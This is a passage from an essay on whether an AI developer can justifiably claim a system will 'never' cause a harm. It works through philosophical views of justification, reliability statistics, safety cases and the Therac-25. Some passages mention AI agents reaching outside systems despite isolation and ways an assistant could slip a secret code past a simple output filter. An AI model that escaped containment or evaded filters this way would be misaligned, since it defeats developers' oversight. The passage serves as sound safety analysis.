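or about 0.005%. Yet any one fault would need a special explanation, so she has normic support for the claim that the first filter is sound, and for the same claim about each of the others. By closure, she has normic support for the claim that all million are sound, and so for the never claim. Of 22,000 developers in her position, about one would be right.

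Most people would take this as a refutation, but Smith probably would not, since he takes seriously the idea that a justified belief can be very improbable. He faces the same issue in the preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson raised in the 1960s. An author has carefully checked each of the 100 claims in her book and is justified in believing each one. But she knows that she makes mistakes and that every book as ambitious as hers has turned out to contain some, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. If she is also justified in believing that, then by closure she is justified in believing a contradiction.

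Smith rejects the claims about single tickets in the lottery paradox, but here he accepts all 100 claims and rejects the preface's statement that the book contains an error. The author's record makes an error very likely, but a book without errors would need no explanation, because her research would simply have given the right result each time. She may therefore say that the book very probably contains an error, but not that it does contain one. Smith admits that closure then also justifies her in believing that the book is free of errors. He calls this "a serious cost" and leaves open whether giving up closure would be worse.

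An author who believes each claim in her book, and can't name one she doubts, is perhaps justified in believing that all of them are true. The same reasoning seems unacceptable for the million installations, at least if being justified in a claim is supposed to make it acceptable to state publicly. People who hear "none of these will ever cause the harm" will rely on it, even though the developer has reason to expect ten failures from her own records.

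The hybrid view, which requires a justified belief to have both normic support and a high probability, avoids this result by giving up closure. With a probability threshold of 99%, the developer may vouch for any 1,005 installations together but not for 1,006. The old difficulty then returns, because she could make a thousand separate announcements, each covering a different thousand installations. Each would meet both requirements, and together they would amount to the never claim. Smith reports formal results that come close to showing that no refinement of the statistical view can keep closure.

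### Building normality out of probability

Goodman and Salow try to have both by letting what counts as normal depend on how a person groups the outcomes, that is, on which question she asks. For any one question, everything she believes follows from a single set of answers whose total probability reaches the threshold. So if she believes several claims relative to that question, she also believes their conjunction, and that conjunction is probable.

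The developer's beliefs now depend on what she asks. With a threshold of 90%, the million installations give these results:

| Question | What the developer may believe |
|---|---|
| Is the filter in installation 1 faulty? | It is sound |
| How many of the filters are faulty? | Between 5 and 15 |
| Exactly which filters are faulty? | At most 14 are, but she can't rule out a fault in any particular one |

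The third answer may look odd, because "none of them" is the most probable single answer to that question. But its probability is only 0.005%. To reach 90%, she has to keep every possible combination of up to 14 faulty filters, and each installation appears in some of those combinations.

She may not make the never claim under any of the three questions, and under the second she is justified in believing it is false. These verdicts are sensible, but she can vouch for installation 1 only while she asks about that installation alone, and she has to switch to another question to vouch for installation 2. Closure holds only within a single question, and she needed it to combine claims across questions. The theory also leaves open who picks the question. For a public never claim, the natural question is whether any installation will fail, and the answer is that some will.

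### When the developer learns that one is faulty

Suppose we learn from a trustworthy report that at least one of the million filters is faulty, but not which one. This barely changes the probabilities, since the chance of a fault somewhere was already 99.995%. But on the normic view, it greatly changes what we are justified in believing about the filters.

The developer's evidence now rules out the worlds where all the filters are sound. The most normal worlds left are those with a single fault. If the inspections were all equally thorough, a fault in one installation is no more abnormal than a fault in any other. So for every installation, there is a most normal world where its filter is faulty, and the developer loses normic support for each of her million individual claims. Smith gives the example of a row of cereal boxes on a supermarket shelf. A shopper who learns that one of them is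 empty is no longer justified in believing that any particular box contains cereal until she picks it up or looks inside.

The result is different if some of the claims had weaker support to begin with. Smith imagines trying to impress a primatologist with three facts, one from an encyclopaedia, one from a newspaper and one that he picked up in conversation. She tells him that something he just said is wrong, but someone leads her away before she can say which fact it was. Smith thinks he may keep the first two beliefs and give up only the one from the conversation. He proves that, on the normic view, learning that one of several claims is false removes the support only for those that had the least. If 1,000 of the filters had one inspection and the rest had two independent ones, the report would remove the developer's justification for her claims about the 1,000. She could keep her other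 claims, though with weaker support than before.

The philosopher Francesco Praolini objects to this treatment with a case in which an all-knowing referee tells an author that *exactly* one claim in her book is false. Praolini thinks that this is good news and should make her more confident of each claim. The numbers for the filters bear him out:

| What the developer knows | Chance that a given filter is faulty | Normic support for "this filter is sound"? | Normic support for "all of them are sound"? |
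|---|---|---|---|
| The inspection reports and the past fault rate | 1 in 100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, and that at least one filter is faulty | Just over 1 in 100,000 | No | No |
| The same, and that exactly one filter is faulty | 1 in a million | No | No |

Smith replies that Praolini assumes what he needs to prove. If closure holds, the author was already justified in believing her book had no errors, so hearing about one error is not better news than she should have expected. This reply is consistent, but it means the developer has to withdraw a million assurances when she learns that her customers are ten times safer than she had thought.

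The argument depends on the difference between a 99.995% chance that some filter is faulty and certainty that one is. The 99.995% comes from the fault rate, and on Smith's view it gives no support to the claim that some filter is faulty, because a million successful inspections would need no special explanation. An engineer might disagree, since if her records predicted ten faults and a full audit found none, she would probably suspect the audit. Littlejohn and Dutant mention a similar thought in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, using a newspaper headline that a local football team "expects no surprises this season". Each surprising result would be abnormal, but a season without any might be abnormal too. Smith's framework can't allow this, because he treats "at least one filter is faulty" as exactly as normal as the most normal way for it to be true, which is for just one filter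 to be faulty. If that would be abnormal whichever filter it was, then it is abnormal for there to be any fault at all.

Most reports are also less than certain. Smith suggests comparing the support a report gives with the support for the weakest of the claims it threatens. If the report gives at least as much support, some of the claims lose theirs. If it gives less, the developer may be entitled to dismiss it.

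News about a wider group raises the same problem. In an example from Backes, Helen has a peanut allergy and has ordered a brownie labelled "peanut free" when she reads that a bag of contaminated flour has gone into circulation. Backes thinks she is still justified in believing the label, since the flour almost certainly went elsewhere. Smith disagrees, because if she could justifiably keep that belief, she could justifiably believe the same of every cake in the city, and closure would then let her conclude that none of them contained the flour. He adds that people take such news very seriously in practice. When shoppers in Australia found sewing needles in a few strawberries in 2018, supermarkets took strawberries off the shelves, although people there ate millions of them every week.

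He treats Backes's other main example differently. Helen owns a flat in New York and reads that fire has gutted a flat in the city. If she knows that hers has sprinklers and safe wiring, the most normal explanation is that a less well-protected flat burned down, and she can keep believing she still has hers. A developer who reads that somebody's filter has failed is in the same position if her filters have safeguards that others lack.

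### The eye test, the judge and the missing knowledge

Littlejohn and Dutant think the normic view goes wrong in cases like these. In their first example, a patient reads out a long series of letters and numbers, all of which she sees clearly, and the doctor tells her she made exactly one mistake. They think she is still justified in believing each of her answers and what the doctor said. The normic view implies that she can't be justified in all these beliefs, because there is no world in which they are all true.

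Littlejohn and Dutant offer Smith two answers. He could say that only some of her beliefs lose their justification, but they all seemed equally good to her, so some hidden fact about normality would have to determine which ones. Or he could say that they all lose it, which Littlejohn and Dutant find too sceptical. Their second example makes the problem more pressing. A judge has convicted many defendants on good evidence, and a reliable informant tells her that exactly one of them was innocent. If all her beliefs about their guilt lose their justification, and punishment requires a justified belief in guilt, she should release everyone. She would be no better placed than someone who knows only that 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, yet one of the normic view's main attractions was that it treated that kind of evidence differently from a witness's word.

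Smith answers that the judge's evidence was probably better in some cases than in others, and that she can see which, so no fact hidden from her determines which convictions are doubtful. For the eye test, he accepts that the patient must give up all her beliefs if they really were equally justified, though he notes that people mix up some letters and numbers more easily than others. This is a good answer about the judge, but it works less well for mass-produced filters, which manufacturers try to make and inspect in exactly the same way. Even if the patient has to give up her belief in each single answer, she may still believe that all but one were right. A developer could likewise say that all but one of her installations are sound.

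The second challenge concerns sentences like "The filter is sound, but I don't know that it is." It seems that nobody could justifiably believe such a sentence, but Littlejohn and Dutant show that the normic view may allow it. Suppose the developer's evidence supports the claim that the filter is sound but not the claim that she *knows* it is. Then in some of the most normal worlds that fit her evidence, the filter is sound and she doesn't know it. If she learns that she doesn't know it, those worlds become the most normal ones that fit her evidence. In all of them the filter is sound and she doesn't know it, so her evidence supports the whole sentence.

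Smith could block the argument by insisting that evidence for a claim always supports the claim that one knows it. Littlejohn and Dutant think this is too strong, and give the example of a glance at a clock without minute marks. From the glance, a person learns that the hand is within some range and nothing more precise, but it is improbable on her evidence that she knows exactly that rather than something slightly different. Smith could instead accept the result, since some philosophers think it is fine to believe a claim while thinking that one can't know it. But he also thinks that people may assert what they justifiably believe, so the developer could then publish the sentence.

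Littlejohn and Dutant propose moving normality into the theory of knowledge. On their proposal, a person knows a claim when the basis of her belief would lead her only to truths in every situation at least as normal as her own. They then offer three ways to define justification by way of knowledge, all of which let the patient keep each of her answers. The three come apart over the million installations:

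- A belief is justified if someone in exactly the same state of mind could have known it. A developer with the same million reports whose filters all happened to be sound could know that they were, so the never claim seems to be justified.
- A belief is justified if the person can't know that she doesn't know it. Our developer has only the odds against her, and odds don't give knowledge, so the never claim again seems to be justified.
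- A belief is justified if it is probable enough that the person is in a position to know it. The chance that she can know that all the filters are sound is at most 0.005%, so the never claim is not justified.

The last version does best here. It can permit the claim about one inspected installation while ruling out flat claims about the sampling assistant, because a developer relying on odds is never in a position to know them. To do this, it gives up closure. It must also assume that a fault in one installation doesn't make the developer's situation less normal when she considers another. Otherwise a single faulty filter would stop her from knowing that any of the others were sound, and the chance that she knew even one was sound would be tiny. Littlejohn and Dutant deliberately leave such details open.

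### A million marbles

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument about modal safety also raises the problem of whether one person's bad luck can spoil another person's knowledge. Even if it is not a close possibility that a single dropped marble tunnels through the floor, suppose that so many people each drop one that at least one marble will probably tunnel. It seems natural that whatever has a high chance of happening could easily happen. If so, there is a nearby world where some marble tunnels, and the person who dropped it has a false belief about where it will land. The people dropping marbles are all in the same position, so it would be arbitrary to say that only some of them know where their marbles will land. Yet it would be just as strange if none of them knew, since nobody's knowledge of her own marble should depend on how many strangers are dropping theirs.

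The marble example would require an astronomical number of people, but the filter example requires only a million customers, each of whom believes that the filter she receives tomorrow will be sound.

This argument doesn't rely on closure, so denying closure won't answer it. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio see three possible responses. One is to say that a person can know a claim as long as it is true in most nearby worlds. On this view, closure fails even in everyday reasoning from two premises. Someone could know that it is raining, and that if it is raining she should take an umbrella, without knowing that she should take one.

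Another option is to give each belief its own set of nearby worlds. A customer's belief that her filter is sound is safe if the filter is sound in all the worlds near that belief, whatever happens to other people's filters. Giving each person her own set would not be enough, because one person may hold a million such beliefs, as the developer does. Closure fails here too, since a belief in the conjunction is a separate belief with its own nearby worlds. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call this a serious option. It fits the installations well, because each customer can know that her own filter will be sound, but nobody can know that all of them will be.

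The remaining option is to deny that whatever has a high chance of happening could easily happen. Williamson has to deny this because, in his lecture on probability and danger, he keeps closure and accepts that in extreme cases people know things that were objectively improbable. If a high chance of being false meant that a conjunction could easily be false, nobody could know such a conjunction. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object that modal safety then loses the connection with danger that made it attractive. Williamson, in *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, points out that some of the central issues arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge, not only for his.

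On this last option, the one developer in 22,000 whose filters are all sound might know that they are. The others would have the same reports and hold the same belief, but they would be wrong. No developer can tell whether her own filters are all sound, so this option doesn't help her decide what to say.

### Risks that are each small enough to ignore

The same problem arises for decisions. Suppose each faulty filter in the million installations would cause $10 million of harm, and a $20 backup would prevent it. A customer thinking about her own machine may feel that a 1 in 100,000 chance is small enough to ignore, and skip the backup. If every customer does this, together they save $20 million and should expect $100 million of harm. Skipping the backup is a mistake even for one customer, because it saves $20 but adds an expected loss of $100, though the mistake is much easier to see when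 the losses are added up.

Regulators and philosophers call a risk *de minimis* if one may legitimately ignore it. The usual proposal is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, but whether one may ignore a risk then depends on how one describes it. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, each customer may ignore the chance that her own filter is faulty, but the developer may not ignore the 99.995% chance that at least one filter is.

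Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, sets the threshold by abnormality instead. An agent may ignore every state that would need too much explanation, given her evidence, and weigh her options over the remaining states, or she may keep every state and maximize expected value in the ordinary way. On this theory, whether the risk from the installations may be ignored no longer depends on how it is described, but the result is unwelcome. A fault somewhere is no more abnormal than a fault in one particular filter, so if the customers may ignore their risks, the developer may ignore the ten failures she expects.

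Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson, as Smith reports their paper, object that his theory can permit an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose the backup is free, makes no difference if the filter is sound, and prevents the harm if the filter is faulty. If the developer ignores the possibility of a fault, having the backup and not having it look equally good, so she may choose either. Smith says he could accept this, but he also suggests breaking such ties by ordinary expected value, which would require her to take the free backup. This repair only works for ties, however, and if each backup cost even one cent, there would be no tie. The theory would then let her save $10,000 and leave all ten expected failures in place.

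Their second objection, that the theory lets people ignore risks they could easily reduce, covers that case. They mention illnesses such as Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms at first. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably book a holiday without considering Lyme disease. If she knew of a tick bite, her having the disease would need less explanation, and she might have to consider it. By the same reasoning, a developer who learned that one of her filters was faulty could no longer treat a fault as abnormal.

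They also object that nobody should ignore very severe outcomes, and give the example of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release. Smith answers that a high level in one building isn't abnormal just because the *average* level is known to be low. It would be abnormal if the materials had tested clean, and a builder might then ignore the possibility. He accepts that some extreme outcomes will still count as negligible, and thinks that they should. His example is a shopper choosing between two shops. The route to one passes diplomatic buildings, which very slightly raises the chance that she will crash into an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and set off a nuclear war. If she includes that chance in her calculation, it could outweigh the distance and the prices.

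He is probably right about the shopper. But she has no records of how often shopping trips lead to war, and no reason to expect even one war from all the world's shopping trips combined. The developer, by contrast, has a measured fault rate, a count of her installations and a forecast of ten failures.

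## What evidence other than test counts could support “never”?

A developer who can't run trillions of failure-free tests can look for evidence that the system cannot cause the harm. Such evidence can help even if it is not conclusive. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls a component "possibly perfect" if it may have no faults that lead to a critical failure. If it has none, it will never fail critically, however long it is used. Only critical failures count, so a filter that sometimes blocks harmless requests can still be perfect if it never lets through instructions for making a nerve agent.

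Let θ now stand for the probability that the system cannot produce the specified harm under the stated conditions. If it can't, it will get through any number of interactions without a failure, so

chance of no failure in N interactions ≥ θ, for every N.

This lower limit doesn't fall as traffic grows. The filtered assistant has a θ of 0.999, which is why its chance of failing stayed at 0.1% whether it ran for a day, a year or fifty years. The sampling assistant has a θ of zero, so the formula provides no assurance that it won't fail.

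*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that will face 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will have no accident, an engineer who relied on failure rates would have to show a rate of at most about one failure in 100,000 demands. A 90% probability that the software has no dangerous faults would also be enough, even if the system faced 10 million demands.

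A tiny failure rate is not a good substitute for zero. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that the failure rate per query is at most one in a trillion. At a billion queries a day, the chance of a year without failures could be as low as 69%, and of ten such years as low as 2.6%. If the developer were 99% sure that the rate was zero, both chances would be at least 99%.

But a high θ alone doesn't make a system acceptable. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software that has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophic faults, but would cause a disaster on one flight in a hundred if it had one. They think regulators and the public would also want evidence about how bad the software could be if it did contain a fault. The filtered assistant's developer should expect the same demand, since a faulty filter would let through a thousand harmful answers a day.

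### What ten million clean tests show

A clean run of three million tests would cut the chance of a faulty filter to about 1 in 20,000. Suppose that both assistants instead pass ten million. A faulty filter had only an e⁻¹⁰ chance of doing so, or 0.000045, so the probability that the filter is faulty is now

(0.001 × 0.000045) / (0.999 + 0.001 × 0.000045) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.

It has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 5 in 100 million.

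The sampling assistant had a 99% chance of passing the same tests. Its failure rate is still one in a billion, and it has a 63% chance of giving a harmful answer the next day.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends judging evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its negation. One measure it discusses takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts its probability if the claim is false, and divides the difference by their sum. Strong evidence scores close to 1 and useless evidence close to 0. Ten million clean tests score 0.9999 as evidence that the filter is sound, but 0.005 as evidence that an assistant cannot cause the harm, rather than causing it once in a billion answers.

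### What if nobody knows how a faulty filter behaves?

The result for the filtered assistant depends on the assumption that every faulty filter lets through exactly one harmful answer in a million. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids such assumptions. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes how the engineer states only the prior beliefs she has strong evidence for. Many priors will fit those beliefs, and she uses the one that gives the lowest chance of future success after the tests she has seen.

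If she is willing to state only θ, Strigini and Povyakalo show that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate, q. After m clean tests, the chance that the next N interactions are clean is then

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(m + N)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^m].

If q were high, the tests would almost certainly have revealed a failure. If it were extremely low, it would hardly matter in the future either. The worst value lies somewhere between, and it gives these minimum chances of future operation without a failure:

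| θ before testing | N equal to the number of clean tests | N ten times that number | N of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.975% | 99.93% | 99.9% |

The filtered assistant gives 36,500 times as many answers in a year as it gave in its ten million tests. The worst case is now a fault that lets through about one harmful answer in 35 billion. A filter with that fault would almost certainly pass the tests and then fail about ten times during the year. The chance of at least one failure therefore stays at 0.1%, instead of falling to 5 in 100 million as in the earlier calculation. To claim the lower figure, the developer needs evidence about how her filter can go wrong. For example, she might know that the only possible fault is a missing file of rules, and have measured what gets through when the file is missing.

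Assumptions that are pessimistic before testing can still lead to optimistic predictions afterwards. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that her software has no faults and that, if it has any, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She is assuming that faulty software fails half the time on average, but software that bad would soon fail a test. After 1,000 clean tests, her assumptions give a 99.95% chance that the next 1,000 uses will be clean, while the worst-case method guarantees only an 83% chance. Strigini and Povyakalo call this kind of conservatism deceptive. Salako and Muhammad add that a prior which is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, so an engineer can't choose one safe prior and reuse it for every claim.

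These calculations still assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable failure rate may be very likely to pass a long series of tests, for instance if its failures come in rare bursts. Their method includes the engineer's doubts about independence in the calculation.

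The filter also has to stay as it was when the developer tested it. If each monthly update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling it without anyone noticing, the chance of this happening within a year is 0.12%, more than 20,000 times the probability of a fault that remained after the ten million tests. Protecting the filter from bad updates would be a much better use of the developer's time than running more tests.

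A single failure reduces θ to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage of their approach because it matches practice, in which engineers usually withdraw a supposedly faultless product that fails and look for the cause. For systems that sometimes fail, conservative inference can still support a claim about how often they fail, but not a claim that they never do. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to self-driving cars.

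### A simple block behind a complex model

A bare model that samples from its full output distribution can't be perfect in this sense, but a simpler component that checks its answers might be. Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of a similar problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The main system contained about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim the software was correct. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and might have had no design faults.

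Littlewood and Rushby show that an engineer can estimate how often a main system and its backup will both fail by multiplying the main system's failure rate by the probability that the backup is *imperfect*, meaning that it contains a fault. She can't multiply the two systems' failure rates, because the same demand may cause both to fail. But whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes next. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.

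This makes a large difference to a never claim. Suppose all the sampling assistant's answers pass through a simple block that has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The average failure rate falls to one in 100 billion, which still means 3.65 expected failures a year. If those failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 97%. But they can happen only if the block is imperfect, so the chance of any failure is at most 1%, however long the deployment lasts.

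The model and the block could still share a cause of failure. For example, the same team might misunderstand which outputs are dangerous and make the same mistake in both. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for such causes, and doubt that anyone could justify putting it below about 1 in 100,000. They find it credible that a carefully analysed component has between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, though they admit that nobody had experience of estimating this chance. On these figures, even a very good block would make it only 99% to 99.99% probable that the system will never cause the harm.

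Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence for θ. A company may have made a series of similar products without faults, or it may know what share of faults its checks usually catch. In both cases, though, nobody can be certain that an earlier product had no faults, only that none had been found. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to test whether following software standards justifies this kind of confidence.

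### What could make a harm impossible?

The simplest reason a system can't cause a harm is that it lacks something it would need. An assistant with no connection to a bank can't transfer money, and one that can only choose between five harmless prewritten replies can't write instructions for chlorine gas. To say "never", the developer must assume that it knows everything the system can reach and that nobody will add to it. That assumption can be wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had reached outside systems the month before.

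A developer can also argue that the system lacks the skill to cause the harm, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call an inability argument in *Safety Cases*. A red team, acting as attackers, lists ways of causing the harm and designs tasks that a model would have to complete to carry them out. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks, even after extra training on them. The argument assumes that the red team is about as good as users at finding dangerous strategies. Clymer and colleagues think this could be hard to justify, since users may combine the model with other software in ways the team never tried. Failed attempts are also weaker evidence than a missing connection, because the next attempt might succeed. Some harms need no unusual skill. For example, an assistant that can hold an ordinary conversation may already be able to encourage someone's delusion.

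A developer can also block a precisely defined output. Suppose an assistant has access to a secret 16-digit code. A short program could check each complete answer and withhold any that contains those digits in that order. The developer could then defend the claim that the assistant will never send that sequence in a single answer, assuming that all answers pass through the check and nobody alters the program. But the assistant could write the code backwards, spell it out in words, or give one digit per message, so the developer can't claim on this basis that the assistant will never reveal the code.

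Most harms that worry people are more like revealing the code than printing a sequence. Whether an answer counts as dangerous instructions, bad medical advice or manipulation depends on its meaning and often on who reads it. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call a difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires a "semantic gap". Such gaps arise partly because the system's surroundings are unpredictable, and partly because people hand over decisions that would otherwise need intuition or ethical judgement. A developer can train a second model to recognize harmful meanings, but that model will also make mistakes, so she loses the certainty the fixed check gave her.

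A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification allows, which no test could do. Rueß and Burton discuss an automatic emergency brake for cars. If engineers can identify a set of states from which the car can be kept safe, they must then prove that braking in any of those states always leads to another state in the set.

The proof applies to the real system only if the specification describes the harm correctly and the mathematical model matches the real car and road. Littlewood and Rushby also mention doubts about the proof tools and about parts of the system, such as sensors, that the proof may leave out. The developer with the secret code could probably prove that her short program withholds every answer containing the sequence, but she couldn't prove that no answer will ever hurt a reader, because nobody knows how to specify that formally.

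On the statistical view, structural evidence raises θ, and a high enough θ justifies a "never" claim for any length of time. Modal safety depends on whether the missing connection, block or proven program would also have prevented the harm in nearby worlds, whatever the developer believes about it. On the normic view, structural evidence can support "never" if the harm could occur despite that evidence only through a fault or interference that would need explaining.

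### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. Without justifying either figure, AECL's 1983 safety analysis had assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode.

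The analysis considered only hardware faults and random disturbances as causes of computer failure. It left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. But one of the remaining errors could cause an overdose if an operator edited the treatment settings quickly, so it became more likely to appear as operators gained practice.

After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, changed the design, and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. When a hospital in Washington State asked about a patient's injuries, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them.

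An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same editing error, but it had separate hardware interlocks that prevented an overdose. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, which removed the best reason to say "never". AECL's tiny probability estimates could not reveal the mistake, because AECL had calculated them assuming the software was sound.

### Putting the assumptions in writing

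A *safety case* is meant to make such assumptions explicit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, and traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case breaks a general safety claim into smaller ones and explains how the evidence supports each.

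A safety case normally makes a weaker claim than "never". Clymer and colleagues want a developer to argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. The filtered assistant would be exactly at that threshold, however long the period was.

Feakins and colleagues complain that many safety cases for advanced AI rest on the developer's failure to find problems in a finished system. In aviation, they argue, a system is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because test aircraft don't crash. Their criticism applies to the sampling assistant, since a clean test record is all its developer could offer. They want a safety case to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired.

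It is difficult to show that an AI system lacks an ability. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and often have no agreed set of right answers to test it against. If a company builds on another company's model, that model may also change without notice, which could suddenly invalidate an argument that the system lacks some ability.

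Bloomfield and Rushby set a demanding standard for these arguments, called indefeasibility. Someone is justified in believing a claim only if she has dealt with every doubt she has identified, and no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion. A justified claim should therefore be able to withstand new information. They call a reason for doubt a *defeater*. It may contradict the claim directly or show that the evidence is too weak to support it. In one of their examples, engineers trust a program that marks test results because it worked well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that record may not show that the program will mark the new results correctly.

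They also want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. If they don't, the engineer has to write down what is missing and find evidence for it. Under this rule, AECL would have had to state that the software had no dangerous errors before it could conclude from reliable hardware that the machine was safe, and someone might then have asked for evidence.

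Bloomfield and Rushby's standard of indefeasibility allows doubts to remain if the engineer has examined them and consciously accepted them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise treats a safety case as incomplete until its makers have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. But under indefeasibility, a case also fails if there may be doubts that nobody has thought of, and there almost certainly are for a public chatbot that anyone can ask anything. A developer is much more likely to meet the standard with a claim about 16 digits than with one about dangerous advice.

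### Bounding the risk of each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action just before the system takes it. It compares the method to a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If even the most worried member thinks an action is safe enough, then so does the member who is right.

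Some theories fit the data much better than others, so the method consults only the plausible ones. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data, and keeps each theory that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any theory kept,

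at every step and for every action considered.

This holds even if earlier observations affect later ones. But it requires a list of theories that includes the true one and a prior that gives it nonzero probability. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data, but it holds only after the system has seen enough data, and they don't say how much is enough.

They tried the method on an imaginary gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. The 1,024 possible theories were equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 1 in 20,000. The method blocked almost every action when α was close to zero and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to 1.

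A limit on the risk of each action is not a never claim, because the risks add up. If the method allows only actions whose estimated risk is at most C, the chance of any harm in N actions is at most

δ + N × C.

If a system took a billion actions a day for a year, a δ of 1% and a C of one in ten trillion would keep this below 5%.

Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into a form the method can use in calculations. They also expect a trained model to estimate the probabilities, and its errors could be dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) acknowledges that exact Bayesian inference is usually impractical, and recommends using safety margins to allow for the error and declining to act when the uncertainty is large. With a limit of one in ten trillion, a single plausible theory under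 which the risk was slightly higher would block an action, so the system might be able to do very little.

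## How should a developer word a claim about a rare harm?

A developer who lacks the evidence to say that a harm will never happen can instead report her test results, state an upper bound on the failure rate, estimate the number of failures, describe the system's design, or say what the system cannot do while a given condition holds. Any of these statements can be true and still leave people believing that the harm will never happen.

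Suppose the sampling assistant and the filtered assistant have both passed ten million tests, and their developers want to make a public statement about instructions for making chlorine gas.

### "We found none"

The most modest option is to report the tests. Either developer could say:

"Our grader found no instructions for making chlorine gas in the answers to ten million queries we drew at random from last month's traffic. In a separate trial, it caught 98 of 100 answers that contained such instructions."

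To make this claim, the developer needs only an honest record of the tests, including any runs she discarded. But readers may easily take "none in ten million" to mean "none", and the sampling assistant had a 99% chance of passing even though it gives about one harmful answer a day.

A smaller medical trial shows the same problem. Stanford University (2026) describes feedback on 100 hospital discharge summaries written with AI. Hallucinations (false or misleading statements that the AI made up) appeared in 2% of them, and "No severe harm was reported." By the rule of three, severe harm could still follow from up to about 3% of such summaries. The result also depends on who judges the harm. One physician thought a summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it didn't mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers decided it posed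 no risk.

### "The rate is below one in 100,000"

The rule of three turns ten million clean tests into an upper limit on the failure rate. Ignoring the few failures that the grader misses, the developer could say:

"For queries like those we tested, we estimate that fewer than 3 in 10 million get such instructions. Our method gives a correct limit 95% of the time. At a billion queries a day, this limit would allow up to 300 such answers a day."

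Without the last sentence, most readers would see only a tiny number.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts notes about hospital patients, advertised rates of this kind. It announced in a press release that the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). A rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 severe hallucinations. If each was in a different patient's summary, about one patient in 72 would have had one, which sounds much worse than 0.1%.

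The company later advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000 for "severe" ones, according to Healthcare Dive. The two limits are equal, and are 100 times lower than the one in the 2023 press release. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* put the total output at more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, the new limit would allow up to about 54 severe hallucinations in that many summaries.

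To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contain a severe hallucination, a company needs to check about 300,000 summaries properly and find none. Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it selected summaries at random and used a second AI system to flag any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries. The physician could clear false alarms but would not see hallucinations the second system missed. If that system caught only 60% of severe hallucinations, the company would need about 500,000 summaries.

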